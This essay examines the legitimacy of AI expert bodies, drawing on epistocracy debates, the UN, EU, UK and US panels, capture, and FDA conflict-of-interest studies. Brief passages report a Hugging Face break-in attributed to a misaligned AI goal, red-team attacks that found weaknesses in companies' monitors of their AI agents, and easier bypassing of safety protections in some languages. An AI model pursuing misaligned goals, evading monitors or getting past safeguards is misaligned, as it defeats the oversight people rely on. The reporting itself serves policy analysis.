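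Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that the condition doesn't block every argument for rule by experts. It is probably least likely to block arguments for narrow authority, such as authority over whether a model passes an agreed test. Lippert-Rasmussen also suggests a simpler reason why greater expertise may not justify power. The way people decide can affect which options they have. Suppose experts would always choose the best of options worth 3, 5 and 6, while a legislature would choose the middle one of options worth 6, 8 and 10. The legislature would get 8 and the experts would get 6. This could happen with AI if companies or foreign governments cooperated more readily with an elected government than with a commission they considered partisan.

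### An argument that needs no such condition

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, rejects rule by experts without relying on qualified acceptability. He thinks the best reason to obey an expert is that doing so makes up for your own unreliability. That reason applies only if you are better at identifying the expert than at answering the question yourself.

For example, suppose a citizen judging alone is right about AI models 60 per cent of the time. One panel is right 80 per cent of the time, and a rival panel always gives the opposite answer, so it is right 20 per cent of the time. If the citizen picks the better panel with probability q, the chance of ending up with the right answer is:

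0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q)

This is higher than 60 per cent only if q is above two-thirds. A citizen with a 60 per cent chance of picking the better panel would be right 56 per cent of the time, so would do better to ignore both panels.

Political authority also has to cover most of the population, so most people would have to identify the same expert. Viehoff thinks this is very unlikely in a society with diverse moral views. People who can't make shoes can still judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, but they can judge someone's moral expertise only by their own moral opinions. Deciding whether to release an AI model also takes moral judgement, because somebody has to weigh possible medical advances against possible deaths.

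People could instead obey whoever holds an official title without knowing why the title deserves trust, as children obey their parents. Viehoff thinks this would soon go wrong in politics because titles bring money and respect, so people without the relevant knowledge would try to get them. Those in power would have little reason to correct this, and normally no outsider could step in.

Viehoff's objection depends on how much people actually disagree, so it would weaken if the public came to trust one AI panel. Estlund's might not, because he holds that a justification fails if any qualified objection to it is possible, even if everyone now accepts the justification. He argues that people change their minds, and a lasting policy should not bind them to what they believed when it began.

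### Delegation by an elected legislature

Even if these arguments are right, an elected legislature could still create an AI commission and fill it with experts. The commission's orders would bind companies because it had legal authority, and its members' knowledge would explain only why the legislature chose them. Viehoff makes this distinction, arguing that if an office already has authority on other grounds, whoever appoints someone to it has some reason to choose the more reliable candidate, even if the people subject to the office can't tell who that is.

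The fallacy need not return when the legislature picks the members. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, says that when a system singles out one group for extra voting power, everyone else can ask "why them and not me?" Majority rule avoids the question because it gives everyone the same vote. A commission does single out a group, but its defenders don't have to persuade each citizen that the members are wiser, because they can say that an elected body chose the members and can dismiss them. In the opening chapter of *Expertise and Democracy*, Holst and Molander discuss this arrangement as epistocracy, or rule by those who know, "by democratic delegation". According to Holst, they find the standard objections to it ineffective and think the remaining problem is one of institutional design.

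Delegation avoids the simple form of the fallacy, but how fully depends on how much the legislature has decided for itself. Viehoff gives the example of a country whose citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of disease. If obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to do that, the scientist's orders may bind them. An AI agency with a narrow, testable mandate would have a similar role. An agency told to prevent "unacceptable" risk would be deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits of AI, and its knowledge of AI would not give it a right to make that choice.

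The legislature must also be able to take the power back in practice. Congress has found it difficult to pass AI laws, and it might find them just as difficult to repeal. An expiry date would help, because the commission would lose its power unless the legislature renewed it. Viehoff's advice about offices also supports an expiry date. He warns that rules meant to last for decades may select for the wrong abilities once the problems change, which is less of a concern when voters choose someone for four years. A law that reserved seats for machine-learning researchers could later exclude people the commission needed, such as specialists in biological weapons.

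Revoking a commission's authority can't undo all of its decisions. If the commission is too cautious and blocks a model, a new one can approve it the next year, although people who would have benefited sooner will have lost something. If the commission lets a company publish a dangerous open-weight model, dismissing its members won't bring back the copies people have already downloaded. The power to revoke therefore gives less protection to citizens who fear catastrophe than to those who fear overregulation.

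Viehoff doubts that letting voters remove officials would keep the officials reliable enough for their expertise alone to justify obeying them. He also thinks a system where voters have this power may be fairly harmless, since people who object to rule by experts are mostly trying to protect democracy.

### Delegation across borders

An American commission that approved a dangerous model would also put people in other countries at risk, and those people don't elect Congress. The expert/boss fallacy doesn't strictly apply to them, because the commission gives orders to American companies, not to foreigners. They could still complain that they had been exposed to danger without being asked. Delegation by Congress doesn't answer that complaint, but they could make the same one if Congress or the company made the decision itself.

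An international body with power to bind governments would raise the question of authority directly. The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Holst counted more than forty EU agencies in 2014, along with about a thousand expert groups and committees that the European Commission routinely consulted, and wrote that the EU's central bank may be the most independent in the world. Some critics say the Union can't be a democracy because it has no single people to delegate power to it. Lucy Hatton, another contributor to the collection, replies that institutions can help create a people, and that petitions by citizens across the Union could help create several. The Union at least has an elected parliament, which a worldwide AI regulator would lack.

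A treaty would supply some of the missing consent. Governments sign treaties knowingly and can refuse, so they are more like Estlund's patient than most citizens are. But a government that its people can't vote out would be signing for people who never gave it that power. Peter's arbitrator may be a better model for rival states, since each side can accept a ruling without agreeing that the other's experts were right. She uses the example to show how authority is possible without agreement about expertise, and it would require only that each government had a say in choosing the arbitrator.

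The right to withdraw is harder to preserve internationally. A national expert body's power is easier to defend if the legislature can take it back quickly. But an agreement to limit AI capabilities works only if each country expects the others to stay in it. If any member could leave at a month's notice, the rest would have a reason to keep preparing to race. An effective international regulator would therefore have to be difficult to leave, even though its democratic basis would be weaker than a national commission's. Governments could avoid this by having the international body only inspect models and publish its findings, leaving each country to decide how to respond, but then nobody could compel a country to act on the findings.

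## Who sits on AI expert bodies

The United Nations already has a body that publishes findings on AI and leaves governments to decide what to do about them. The General Assembly created this body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel has no right to inspect anyone's models. Some people suspect it of serving scientists who fear catastrophe, while others suspect it of serving technology companies, rich countries or authoritarian governments. Bodies that advise the European Union, Britain and the United States face similar suspicions, most of which are about how the members were chosen.

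### The UN panel

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Secretary-General most of the say over who joins. He issues an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. He must consider governments' nominations and look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve.

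More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's artificial intelligence panel, according to its FAQ, and about one in 65 got a seat. The Secretary-General nominated one person for each seat, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list at once. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

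The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's competence. The United States also complained that the selection was opaque and that authoritarian governments might influence the panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Ukraine objected only to the expert Russia had nominated, because of his links to a state-owned bank. It could not vote against him without voting against the other 39, so it abstained. In practice, the Secretary-General's office chose every member.

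The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most prominent people to warn of catastrophe from AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel writes a yearly report and shorter briefs on civilian AI. It can't make rules, and under the resolution its work should inform policy without prescribing any.

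The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists each member's nationality and main post. Most members are computer scientists. The rest include a philosopher, a physician, two physicists and a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

| Group | Members out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Women | 19 |
| Staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce or Sberbank | 5 |
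| Citizens of EU countries | 10 |
| Citizens of African countries | 8 |
| Citizens of the United States | 2 |
| People with a post at a university in the United States | 8 |

The last two rows show a weakness in the nationality limit. Only two members are American, but eight, including Ressa, hold posts at American universities. The limit on affiliations works better, since Princeton and ETH Zürich each have two members, the most it allows.

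### Three European arrangements

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which has no formal power. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, countries invited to the summit nominated people to an advisory panel, which oversaw the writing of the first edition alongside representatives of the EU and the UN. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to the 2026 edition.

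Article 68 of the EU's AI Act tells the European Commission to select a scientific panel of experts who have up-to-date scientific or technical knowledge of AI and are independent of the companies that provide AI systems and models. A Commission regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60 members, and the Commission must ensure fair representation of countries and of men and women. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission then decides whether to demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, tell the company to restrict or withdraw it.

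Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the technology ministry. Its researchers are civil servants, some of whom came from frontier developers. It recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Ministers set its remit, and it depends on companies to share their models voluntarily. In February 2025, the government dropped "Safety" from its name and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

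| Body | Who chooses the people | Who serves | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | 40 experts from 37 countries | Reports, without recommendations |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain commissioned it; governments nominate the advisory panel | Over 100 experts, chaired by Bengio | Reports |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Up to 60 experts independent of AI providers | Can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model |
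| UK AI Security Institute | The technology ministry, as employer | Civil servants | Tests models that companies share |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department | Federal staff under a director | Tests models that companies share |
| US Super Intelligence Force | The president | Senior officials | Coordinates agencies and reports to the president |

### American appointments

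The American counterpart of the British institute has changed direction more sharply. *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from the algorithm auditing company BABL AI, lists the Biden administration's team. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, was head of AI safety, and Rob Reich, a political theorist, was a senior adviser. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it, described as industry's main point of contact. The following March NIST (2026) listed five areas of work for CAISI. Two were about getting people at home and abroad to adopt American AI, and the others were competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list did not include loss of control or discrimination.

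CAISI's leadership then changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had started (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His acting successor is Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST. ANSI (2026), which coordinates American standards, lists his research subjects as microscopy, biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. An engineer can run a testing agency well, but so many changes of director make it hard to tell what kind of expertise the government wants there.

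On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* adds Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence official and former chief business officer of Uber; and Scott Kupor, who helped build the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and now runs the government's personnel office.

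None of these six has worked as an AI researcher, and Vance, Bessent and Kupor used to be professional investors. The Force is a committee of politicians and officials rather than experts. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so whom it listens to matters more than what its members know. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies as groups it will listen to, but not scientists.

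According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force told AI laboratories to report incidents when it started work in mid-October. On 3 December its members met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to hire its own outside auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of independent board committees by the end of January.

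Industry also has seats on the president's council of science advisers. In March 2026 Trump appointed Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Marc Andreessen, and other technology executives and investors.

### Capture by industry and capture by a camp

An industry or an intellectual camp can capture an expert body. When an industry does, members favour companies because doing so brings them money, jobs or influence. When a camp does, members favour its conclusions because they share its background assumptions and nobody on the body challenges those assumptions. These members may be sincere and have no financial interest to declare.

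Financial conflicts and uniform views also need different remedies. A register of interests would expose a member who owned shares in a frontier developer, but not whether the members all trusted, or all dismissed, the same long theoretical argument. Barring company staff, as the EU does, could even make a panel more uniform if the remaining candidates came from a few university groups funded by the same foundations.

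Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to address both problems while the UN was still negotiating its panel. Their paper, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended a committee of 15 to 20 scientists with no current ties to industry or government. Companies and civil society would advise through separate councils, and each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties. The committee's report would cover "all credible positions" on a question. A council of 40 governments could then change the wording by a two-thirds majority, giving politicians a way to influence the findings. The UN instead allowed company employees to sit on its panel, and the panel's findings, according to its FAQ, don't need the UN's approval.

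Someone's vote often doesn't show which kind of capture influenced it. A venture capitalist might oppose licensing to protect his investments or because he thinks fears of superintelligence are silly. A safety researcher at a frontier developer might support licensing out of fear of AI, while the company supports it to keep smaller rivals out.

### Which side dominates

People who think safety-minded experts dominate can point to the leaders of several bodies. Bengio chairs both of the main international assessments, and Christiano held a senior post in the first American institute. In October 2026 Bengio and Hinton were among about 400 scientists who called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Yet Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded,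 explains that he and Ressa had left recommendations out of the UN panel's first report to keep its work from becoming politicised. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and can campaign for what they like, but governments that already distrust the panel will probably not separate their campaigning from their work on it.

The UN panel's membership gives this charge less support. Only three of the 40 official biographies, those of Bengio, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Qinghua Lu of Australia's national science agency, mention work on AI safety or alignment. About ten mention ethics, responsible AI or social effects. The biographies are short and don't give anyone's estimate of the risk, so the panel could contain more worried members than they suggest. Bengio is the only panel member among the scientists and writers best known for arguing about catastrophe, who also include Hinton, LeCun,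 Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor. Someone with a settled view who led the discussion could have a lot of influence over colleagues who mostly work on other things, though nothing published so far shows that this has happened.

The criticism that companies and investors dominate applies more to the US government's advisers than to the UN body. Five of the UN body's 40 members work for large companies, and at least five more run or helped found smaller ones. Google DeepMind and Meta each have one member, and OpenAI and Anthropic have none. Investors and company executives hold a large share of the US advisory posts, and the president still takes advice from Huang, whose company sells most of the chips that frontier developers use.

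The UN panel includes some critics of present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Sonia Livingstone works on children's rights online, Aleksandra Korolova on the effects of AI on society, and Ressa on the integrity of information. None of the leaders of the British or American institute has a similar focus. Both governments deliberately narrowed their institutes' work, the British to security and the American to security and commerce. Gebru and Torres, who reject the whole discussion of existential risk, are not on the UN panel either.

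Whether rich countries are overrepresented on the UN panel depends on what counts as representation. Africa has a fifth of the seats, slightly more than its share of the world's population, but four of its eight members teach at universities in Europe or North America. One of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé of the University of Luxembourg, also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso, so experts who work abroad can keep ties to home. The EU has ten members, while India, with about three times as many people, has one. The panel would probably have been much more Western if members had been chosen purely for their scientific reputation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues that such panels lose their authority unless they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

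### The dispute over the UN panel's priorities

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, warning above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown that it was independent. They found that it prioritized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gave much less attention to the inequalities that existing systems cause. They wrote that these emphases "mirror the research agendas" of some of the panel's most prominent members.

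Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for not explaining how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether a subject is prominent because the panel judged it important or because of who was on the panel. They also object to the lack of detail about funding and members' interests, but they don't doubt the members' integrity and say the omission is "not evidence of capture". They ask for a published method for setting priorities and a firm separation between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which is hosted by a UN office with its own policy mandate. Dignum had served on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she had no obvious motive to attack the idea.

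The report's resemblance to Bengio's research agenda is, by itself, weak evidence that the other members deferred to him. Bengio studies loss of control because he thinks it is dangerous, and the report would resemble his agenda just as closely if the other members had examined the evidence and agreed with him. Tucker and colleagues rightly conclude that only a record of how the panel chose its topics could distinguish between the two explanations.

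Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who design them. He attributes the omission partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks helps the industry by advertising how powerful its products are. But his own comparison of official definitions weakens the link to Bengio, since the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development removed the words "human-defined" from its definition in 2023, almost two years before the panel existed. He also quotes a passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment.

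The panel has replied only indirectly, through what it has published since. Its FAQ says that it can choose the subjects of its briefs and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including health and education, the economy, human rights, and child safety. That range is broad, but it doesn't address the complaint about how much weight each subject received.

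The panel's first brief, in September, was about loss of control. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. A panel with a different chair might well have picked the same subject, because the break-in had happened only two months before the brief and had worried governments everywhere. Critics could still see the choice as further evidence of the chair's influence.

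A second brief followed in November. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, describes the brief's subject as what countries need to benefit from AI. The brief found that AI has large performance gaps in under-represented languages and that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. This is close to what Tucker and colleagues had found missing, and it is also what China had asked for in February, when its delegate urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". Without evidence of how the panel made its choices, this overlap is a poor basis for inferring China's influence on the November brief, just as the same reasoning is a poor basis for inferring Bengio's influence on the September one.

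### Two governments' departments that changed the experts

In 2025 two American departments changed their scientific advisers in ways that left much less to infer. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers for a new Climate Working Group, all known for doubting that climate change is as serious as most climate scientists think. They worked in private for a few months and argued, in a report published that July, that the mainstream view exaggerated the harm. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Environmental groups sued, and Wright dissolved the group in September.

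In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the federal government. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticised vaccines or vaccine policy. The committee's recommendations affect which vaccines insurers must pay for, while the climate group's report had no comparable effect. In December 2025 the new members voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn.

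Kennedy justified the dismissals by alleging that industry had captured the old committee, which he accused of having conflicts of interest and approving nearly every vaccine. His critics replied that he was giving control of the committee to one faction. The high approval rate could not settle the argument, because an honest committee would also approve most vaccines. Manufacturers usually bring a vaccine to the committee only after large trials have gone well.

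Wright left the existing scientific institutions in place and set up a rival to them, which made his group easier to check. In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the same subject and concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. Kennedy instead changed the membership of a committee whose advice doctors and insurers already followed. The committee kept its name and legal role, and medical societies had to publish their own recommendations to compete with it.

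Most specialists in both fields agreed, so it was obvious when dissenters were selected. A government could do the same to an AI panel with much less embarrassment, because AI researchers disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe that it could fill the panel with well-qualified people from either end of the range.

### The duty of fair balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of a US federal advisory committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. It also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. On paper, the Act therefore covers capture by industry and by one camp of experts.

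Courts have found it difficult to apply the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that committees be fairly balanced in the viewpoints they represent. In 1983, a federal appeals court refused to give groups representing food aid recipients seats on a commission of business executives that President Reagan had asked to find savings in government. The court reasoned that the commission's function was to apply private-sector management methods and that its members were suited to that. In 1989, consumer advocates lost a challenge to a committee on food safety. The three appeal judges each wrote a separate opinion, and one thought that courts should not decide such questions. In 2008, another appeals court rejected a demand for a public health representative on trade committees, finding that the Act gave judges no usable standard.

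Challengers have done better when the imbalance was extreme. In 2020 a judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act because every member came from law enforcement. In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the Energy Department had broken it with the Climate Working Group, but the group had already published its report and disbanded. That case also involved the Act's requirements for open meetings and public records. In March Judge Brian Murphy provisionally suspended Kennedy's appointments and the new committee's votes. He found that the government had probably violated the Act, and that most of the new members had little experience with vaccines.

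The rule would cover only some of the American bodies that deal with AI. It applies to the president's council of science advisers, which includes people from outside government. It exempts committees whose members are all federal officials, so it doesn't stop the president from making the Super Intelligence Force one-sided. It also doesn't cover CAISI's staff.

Going by the 1983 decision, a court might judge a future AI panel's membership by the panel's function. If the panel only had to check whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, biologists and security specialists would be suitable members, whatever they thought about superintelligence. If it had to advise on whether superintelligence was safe to build, leaving out either sceptics or worried experts would be much harder to defend. A court would still have to decide which views deserve a seat, and someone who denies that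 AI poses any risk might claim one.

The UN resolution requires balance by region and gender and a mix of disciplines, and the EU's AI Act requires independence from AI providers. Neither requires a balance of views on AI risk, so either expert body could follow its rules and still consist entirely of people from one side of the debate.

### What would show capture

A panel whose members mostly agree may reflect the evidence. Nearly every member of a competent panel on whether greenhouse gases warm the planet would say yes, and giving half the seats to people who say no would mislead the public. So the share of members who hold a view can't show that a panel has been captured unless it is compared with the share in the field they came from.

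A panel's views on AI risk can be compared, at least roughly, with those of researchers in the field. If an appointer drew seven people at random from the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the chance that all seven would come from the quarter with the lowest estimates of AI risk would be about 1 in 16,000. A panel like that would show that the appointer had selected for low estimates or for something closely tied to them. The appointer could still have a legitimate reason for the selection. For example, a panel of alignment researchers would have high estimates because they chose to study a problem that worried them, but they also know the most about it. The appointer should be able to explain the choice of each member without mentioning that member's conclusions.

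The timing of changes is better evidence. A government that dismisses advisers after unwelcome advice, and replaces them with people who have already promised the opposite, has shown that it chose the replacements for their views. Kennedy's dismissal of a whole committee at once comes close to this. The repeated changes at CAISI don't, because nobody has shown that the Commerce Department dropped Burns for his opinions about risk.

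A second panel with a different appointer can also expose capture, as the National Academies did for the climate group. On narrow questions about AI, the British and American institutes could test the same model separately. If their results agreed, the appointments probably made little difference. The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* are a weaker check on each other because Bengio chairs both.

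Members can also show that they respond to evidence by saying in advance which test results would make them less worried, and then reporting those results as prominently as the alarming ones. In its September brief, the UN panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That position is defensible, but a sceptic could fairly ask what finding would make the panel less worried. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027.

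## Conflicts of interest among experts from AI companies

The EU keeps employees of AI providers off its scientific panel, while the UN gave company employees five of the 40 seats on its own panel. A panel member who works for a frontier developer may judge its models too leniently or a rival's too harshly. But a panel that excludes such people may not know enough to judge the models.

### Why regulators need the companies

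Frontier developers decide who sees a model before the public does. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had worked with the company before, and the refusal worried officials in Whitehall. A government gains little from hiring skilled testers if a company can withhold its models from them.

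Companies also keep much of the evidence about these models private. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. A regulator who reads only what companies publish therefore knows less about the models than the companies do.

Practical skill in training and testing the largest models is just as concentrated. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Governments that want this expertise often hire people who have worked at the companies, as the British and American institutes did with Irving and Christiano.

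The government's smaller budget makes the gap hard to close. The non-profit tester METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, nearly five times CAISI's $15 million budget. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). These figures aren't directly comparable, because they are a budget, a set of pledges and a plan, but the government's is by far the smallest.

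Regulators need what company staff know, but they can sometimes get much of it from outsiders who have had a few weeks of access to the company. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI had also turned up new weaknesses.

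### Kinds of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes the public an honest judgement also stands to gain or lose from their conclusion. This creates a risk of bias but does not prove it, since a panel member who owns shares in a company may still vote against it. Members can also be badly wrong without owning any shares.

Shares in the company are the simplest conflict of interest. An expert who holds them gains if the company's model goes on sale, and anyone can see roughly how much. The expert can remove this conflict by selling the shares before joining the panel.

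An employee of an AI company depends on it for a salary and usually has a duty to keep its secrets. How these ties affect the employee's vote depends on whose model the panel is judging. An employee of a frontier developer might want a competitor's model blocked, or might want lenient treatment for every company in the hope that their own company will receive it later.

Government testers may hope to work for a frontier developer one day, which gives them a reason to avoid antagonizing it. Declaration forms don't record this hope, and testers may not admit it even to themselves.

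Besides grants, AI companies can give academics and non-profit groups free access to the models and computing power they need for research, and can later withdraw it. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

Commitment to a published view differs most from the other conflicts of interest because it need not involve money. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, from a study of American drug committees, discusses it as "intellectual bias." Yudkowsky and Soares have published a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Narayanan and Kapoor have staked much of their reputation on AI being a normal technology. Evidence against either pair's view would embarrass them. But excluding everyone with a published view would rule out most people who have studied the question.

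### What happened on drug committees

The best evidence on whether such interests change decisions comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Members declare their financial ties, so researchers can compare these ties with their votes.

An early study covered 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug advisory committees between 2001 and 2004. HealthDay's *FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest Assessed* reports that at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of members stepped aside. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, excluding the members with conflicts would have reduced the margin in favour of the drug at most meetings but would not have changed the result.

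Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, from 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, with members who had no ties to any affected company.

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with no ties | p-value |
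|---|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 times | 0.03 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times | 0.48 |
| Sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone | 4.97 times | 0.005 |

Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. Suppose a member without ties would vote for the sponsor 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.49 gives about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 69 per cent. For the advisory-board members, the probability would be 88 per cent.

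Pham-Kanter concludes that exclusive ties are associated with a bias towards the sponsor and that ties to several companies are not. "Not all ties are alike," she told Relias Media, warning that a simple count of ties would lose "some good along with the bad". But chance could account for the difference between the two kinds of tie. The p-values imply a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.0 to 2.1 for ties to the sponsor alone and 0.8 to 1.7 for ties to several companies, and these ranges overlap heavily. The result for advisory boards is stronger, with a range of about 1.6 to 15, but that range is too wide to show how large the effect is.

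The study also can't show that the ties caused the votes. Drug companies probably invite people who already think well of their products, and such people would tend to vote for those products even without being paid.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. A member's expertise predicted the vote better than conflicts did. They also found that after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up, which the reformers had not intended.

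This research also has a conflict of interest. Golec presented an earlier report on the subject at a briefing held by an institute at George Mason University. The institute's money came from a former chief executive of the drug company G.D. Searle, according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Panels*. The conflict is a reason to check the findings, but it doesn't refute them.

A 2007 law capped the number of FDA committee members with conflicts of interest, and a 2012 law removed the caps. Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* reports that the FDA struggled to fill its committees in the years between. Removing the caps had been a top priority of the drug industry, according to two critics of the change whose report Medical Xpress (2013) describes.

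Small biases could matter more on an AI panel than on the drug committees, where they rarely changed the outcome because most votes were not close. A panel that includes both camps would often be closely divided on loss of control, so one member leaning slightly towards an employer could decide the vote.

### Whether foundation money is the same

Charitable foundations pay for much of the research on catastrophic risk, including the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. Sceptics sometimes treat this money as equivalent to industry funding, since researchers who concluded that the risk was negligible would weaken the case for their next grant. Foundations also naturally support people whose concerns they find plausible, so the field's views can become uniform without anyone being dishonest.

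The opposite view is that foundations funding work on AI risk don't have the conflict of interest that drug companies have. A drug company loses sales if a committee rejects its drug, but a foundation that learns AI is safer than it feared can spend the money on malaria instead and lose nothing. It therefore has no reason to want an alarming result and may even welcome a reassuring one.

Both answers are partly right. The foundation's interest is unlike a company's, but a researcher who depends on one foundation is in much the same position as a consultant who depends on one company. Pham-Kanter's results give some support to a rule based on how much of a person's income comes from a single source, whatever that source is.

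Charitable funding can also have ties to industry. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund pay for the UN panel, and Tucker and colleagues point out that the fund's wealth came from the technology sector. A foundation whose founder still owned shares in a frontier developer would have an ordinary financial interest. The FDA faces a similar problem with the patients and consumers on its committees. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that the agency has given less attention to their ties to groups that drug companies finance.

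### Employees who asked for a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development. If financial interests determined company experts' views, those with shares in a fast-growing AI company would instead want it to grow as fast as possible.

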